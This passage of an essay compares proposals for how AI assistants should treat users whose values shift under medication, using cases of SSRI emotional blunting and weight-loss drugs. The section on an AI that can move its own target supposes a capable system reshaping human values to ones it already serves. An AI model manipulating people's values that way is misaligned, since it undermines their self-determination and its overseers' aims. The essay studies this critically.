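Ammann suggests judging a change in values by the process that produced it. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Another joins a cult that worships jazz and uses coercive persuasion and mind-altering drugs on its members. The third watches whatever videos a recommender system suggests. All three end up with the same taste, but most people would object to what the cult did.

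For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change depends on how far the person directed the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. The jazz student meets both conditions, while the cult member meets neither. The video watcher's case is mixed because they didn't seek the change and the system served a company's interests, but nobody forced them to keep watching. Ammann's workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, concludes from this that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes, and that they should not prevent legitimate ones, which rules out lock-in.

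Ruth and Omar are alike on the first criterion, since each chose a drug for one purpose and got an effect they hadn't asked for. They differ on the second. Omar can notice that he drinks less, and if he misses drinking, he can stop the injections. Ruth can stop her SSRI too, under supervision, but emotional blunting may have weakened the feelings that would prompt her to. I think this difference is the best available reason for an assistant to raise the subject with her and not with him.

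Ammann says that self-determination can't fully explain legitimacy, which may come in degrees. She wants to test her account on parenting and education, where children direct very little of what happens to them. She also accepts that the criterion is unambitious, because it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

Another objection is that people can't safely stop some changes halfway, such as crossing a dangerous bridge, and might reasonably commit themselves to finishing them. Ammann sees the force of this, but she is wary of relying on what someone's idealised self would accept, because there may be several such selves. SSRIs are a mild version of the problem, because they take weeks to work and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal. For them, being able to stop over a few months is a more sensible standard than being able to stop immediately.

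### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an assistant needs to know which preferences are Ruth's real ones. They argue that an AI should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, and should treat preferences as evidence about how to do the job well. They think a good assistant admits its uncertainty about what someone wants and doesn't pretend that one option is better when two are hard to compare. It gives Ruth's deeper values some priority over her passing requests, and lets those values grow or even drift without manipulating them. It also respects other people's interests.

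Ruth's assistant could then tell her that some people feel numb on SSRIs, ask whether she misses the choir, and do as she says. Omar's could change the beer order and, if he asks, tell him that nobody knows whether the craving will return when he stops the injections. Neither assistant would have to work out what caused the change, which it couldn't do from behaviour alone.

But on this account values should change by acceptable routes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious which changes are legitimate. They leave such questions to negotiation. For medicines, the parties would include drug companies, which gain when people continue treatment, and insurers, which may gain when they stop. When people disagree about what counts as harmful, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to those most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about it. That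 would favour people who have lived with emotional blunting, although those who are still numb and don't mind may be the least likely to take part.

When people don't reach an agreement, the AI could follow norms that they would hypothetically accept. This takes less effort than a real negotiation, but it gives a lot of power to whoever guesses what people would accept.

Shared norms can also make people more alike. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues found that values set by a developer pulled distinct groups towards a common centre. A norm about a healthy social life might make people who like quiet evenings more like everyone else. A norm that assistants should mention known side effects is much safer, because people can agree on it without agreeing on how to live.

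### Putting limits on the change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want AI designers to govern how preferences develop over time. They start from the claims that preferences have layers, that they change, and that people construct them through interaction, including with AI. The layers run from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The AI would try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

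| Constraint | What it requires | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers shouldn't conflict too much | She could pass by ceasing to care about tenants | His craving interferes less with losing weight |
| Reflective endorsement | At a chosen end date, the person wouldn't strongly prefer a readily available alternative | Passes while she is content on the drug | Passes |
| Bounded influence | The AI shouldn't move preferences too far from a baseline | Applies only if the AI influenced her treatment | The same |
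| Epistemic integrity | The AI shouldn't make factual errors worse, and may correct them | It can tell her about numbness | It can tell him about the effect on drinking |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what someone wants, the AI should keep their options open | It might suggest keeping her place in the choir | Little is at stake |

The last two are the most useful for Ruth. Endorsement at an end date has the same weakness as any other judgement she makes under the drug's influence. Also, a person can become more coherent by giving up a value as easily as by living up to it.

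Bounded influence comes closest to dealing with piecemeal change. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between someone's expected preferences with the AI's policy and with a baseline policy, the constraint is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(t) < \delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t$$

Each month's preferences are compared with the baseline, not with the previous month's, so many small steps can't escape notice. Measured monthly, a shift of 0.1 that lasts ten years adds up to 12, while a shift of 1 that lasts a month adds up to 1. But a lasting recovery from depression would use up the budget just as fast as a lasting loss of interest. Kanwal and Tran present the second limit as a limit on speed, but as written it limits distance from the baseline, so someone's preferences could move almost to the limit overnight.

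If Ruth's doctor put her on the SSRI without any input from the AI, the drug is part of the baseline too, so Δ is zero however numb she becomes. The constraint limits what the AI does to people, so it doesn't cover medicines prescribed without the AI's input.

Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. For a heavy drinker, staying close to the baseline could mean leaving him to drink. They conclude that designers must say openly which changes count as improvements. Their framework is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and they do not specify how to measure the distances or where to set the limits.

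### When the AI can move its own target

A very capable AI might influence values far more than any drug does now. Suppose its goal is to serve human values, whatever they are, and it learns that they depend partly on upbringing and culture, both of which it can affect. An agent normally protects its goal, as Gandhi does when he refuses a pill that would make him want to murder. That wouldn't stop this AI from changing human values, because its goal would stay the same. Similarly, someone whose only aim is to wear the latest fashion keeps that aim when fashions change. If she also edits the fashion magazine, she can meet her aim by declaring the clothes she already owns to be next season's look. The AI could likewise meet its goal by changing people's values to ones it already serves.

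Having people want simple things could be convenient for such an AI. For example, a medicine that left everyone content with quiet evenings would suit it well.

Almost anything an AI does will affect human values, so telling it to leave them alone doesn't work. It also can't easily calculate what people would value if it didn't exist. Anchoring it permanently to the values of the 2020s would give one generation a veto over all its descendants, including on questions nobody has thought about yet. Without an anchor, values could drift until they were no longer recognisably human, particularly if people could edit their genes or install brain implants.

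Evolved-values learning is a compromise between these extremes. The AI would discount values that come from damage, such as addiction, trauma or deception. Otherwise it would follow the values people hold at the time, and break ties by consulting the instincts humans evolved with. Genetic changes to values would count only if the altered people could still survive well in the wild with Stone Age tools, and changes made by implants would hardly ever count.

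This proposal is tentative and concerns superintelligent AI, so it may not apply well to prescriptions. Under it, an AI would clearly discount the craving of someone addicted to alcohol. Omar isn't addicted, so the AI would follow his present wishes. Ruth's case is less clear, because the dispute is about whether her indifference is damage, and her panic was arguably damage too. The tie-break helps even less. Humans plausibly evolved to enjoy singing together, but also to eat rich food whenever they could get it, so the tie-break might support her choir and oppose her weight-loss injection.

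### Do we need any of this?

A sceptic could argue that the drug effects are too small to justify all this theory. In the escitalopram experiment, volunteers' choices changed only modestly, and the three women who felt flat on tirzepatide recovered on lower doses. Hardly any study has measured whether people's standards changed along with their feelings. This is a good reason not to build a theory of personal identity into an app that reminds people to take their pills. The argument is weaker for people who have taken an SSRI for ten years, because few studies have looked at such long use, and it fails for dopamine agonists, whose effects can be large.

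Another reply is that today's AI systems don't really act on inferred preferences. Tomašev and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles for their models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people who rate answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they would want for themselves. If Ruth asks a chatbot about stopping her SSRI, principles about medical advice will probably shape the answer more than any estimate of how much she loves singing.

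I find this convincing for single questions, but less so for an assistant that remembers Ruth for years and arranges her week around what she seems to like. Anthropic's document also leaves decisions to the model's judgement where rigid rules would work badly, and the other proposals are attempts to describe good judgement about Ruth.

The most appealing reply is that people help friends whose preferences change, and do it without any theory. A good friend would say, "You used to love that choir. Do you miss it?" and accept the answer. Much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask of an assistant is the same ordinary decency. But an assistant's habits need more scrutiny than a friend's. Ruth has several friends, who notice different things and disagree with each other, while an assistant with tens of millions of users might ask all of them the same question in the same tone, or never ask any of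 them.

Großmann is sceptical in a different way, arguing that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. He argues that the target of alignment varies between people and changes over time, and that AI systems may also alter the values by which people later judge them, which he calls "performative target shift". Even with an agreed target, he argues, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, and rare failures add up. An assistant that answered a million medication questions a day and gave bad advice on one in 10,000 would give bad advice 100 times a day.

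His mathematical results concern worst cases, and he accepts that narrow tasks can be manageable. A company can test whether its assistant mentions numbness when people ask about SSRIs. His argument counts against declaring alignment solved, but not against improving an assistant through such tests.

Großmann's remaining claim, that well-aligned systems can still do harm together, is harder to answer. Suppose a million assistants each help someone like Ruth drop meetings she no longer enjoys. Each assistant serves its user, but the tenants lose their campaign. Most of the proposals above deal with one person at a time, so they would not account for this harm. Norms for a role could address it because they also protect other people's interests, but someone would first have to notice the pattern.

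He recommends watching what AI systems do to society after release, keeping identifiable people responsible, and helping institutions adapt. Medicine already works partly like this, since doctors keep reporting side effects after a drug is approved. He also insists on judging a system by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, an assistant that recommended pramipexole to Marc Mancini before doctors knew about the gambling would not have been misaligned, even though he would still have lost his house.

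### Start, continue or stop?

The proposals differ most in the answers they would support when someone asks an AI directly about a drug. Whatever its target, the AI should tell people to talk to their doctor before changing a dose.

| Target | "Should I start?" | "Should I continue?" | "Should I stop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values fixed at one date | Yes, if it serves what you valued then | Only if it still serves those values | Yes, if it has cost you something you valued then, even if you no longer care |
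| Values averaged over time | Yes, if it suits what you have mostly wanted | More readily the longer you have liked taking it | Less readily the longer you have liked taking it |
| Extrapolated volition | Yes, if you would choose it knowing everything relevant | Yes, if most ways of thinking it over lead you there | Yes, if most of them lead you to stop |
| Legitimate change | You decide, once you know what it might change | Yes, if you are still able to reconsider | Consider a trial reduction if you never agreed to the change |
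| Norms for a role | Here are the known effects, including on emotion | You used to enjoy choir; do you miss it? | Here is what to expect, and the choice is yours |
| Constructive Alignment | Yes, if you have the facts and my influence stays within limits | Yes, if you would endorse it at the review date | If we can't tell what you want, choose what keeps your options open |
| Evolved-values learning | Yes, if it treats an addiction or other damage | Your present wishes decide, unless the drug has damaged them | Yes, if it has damaged them |
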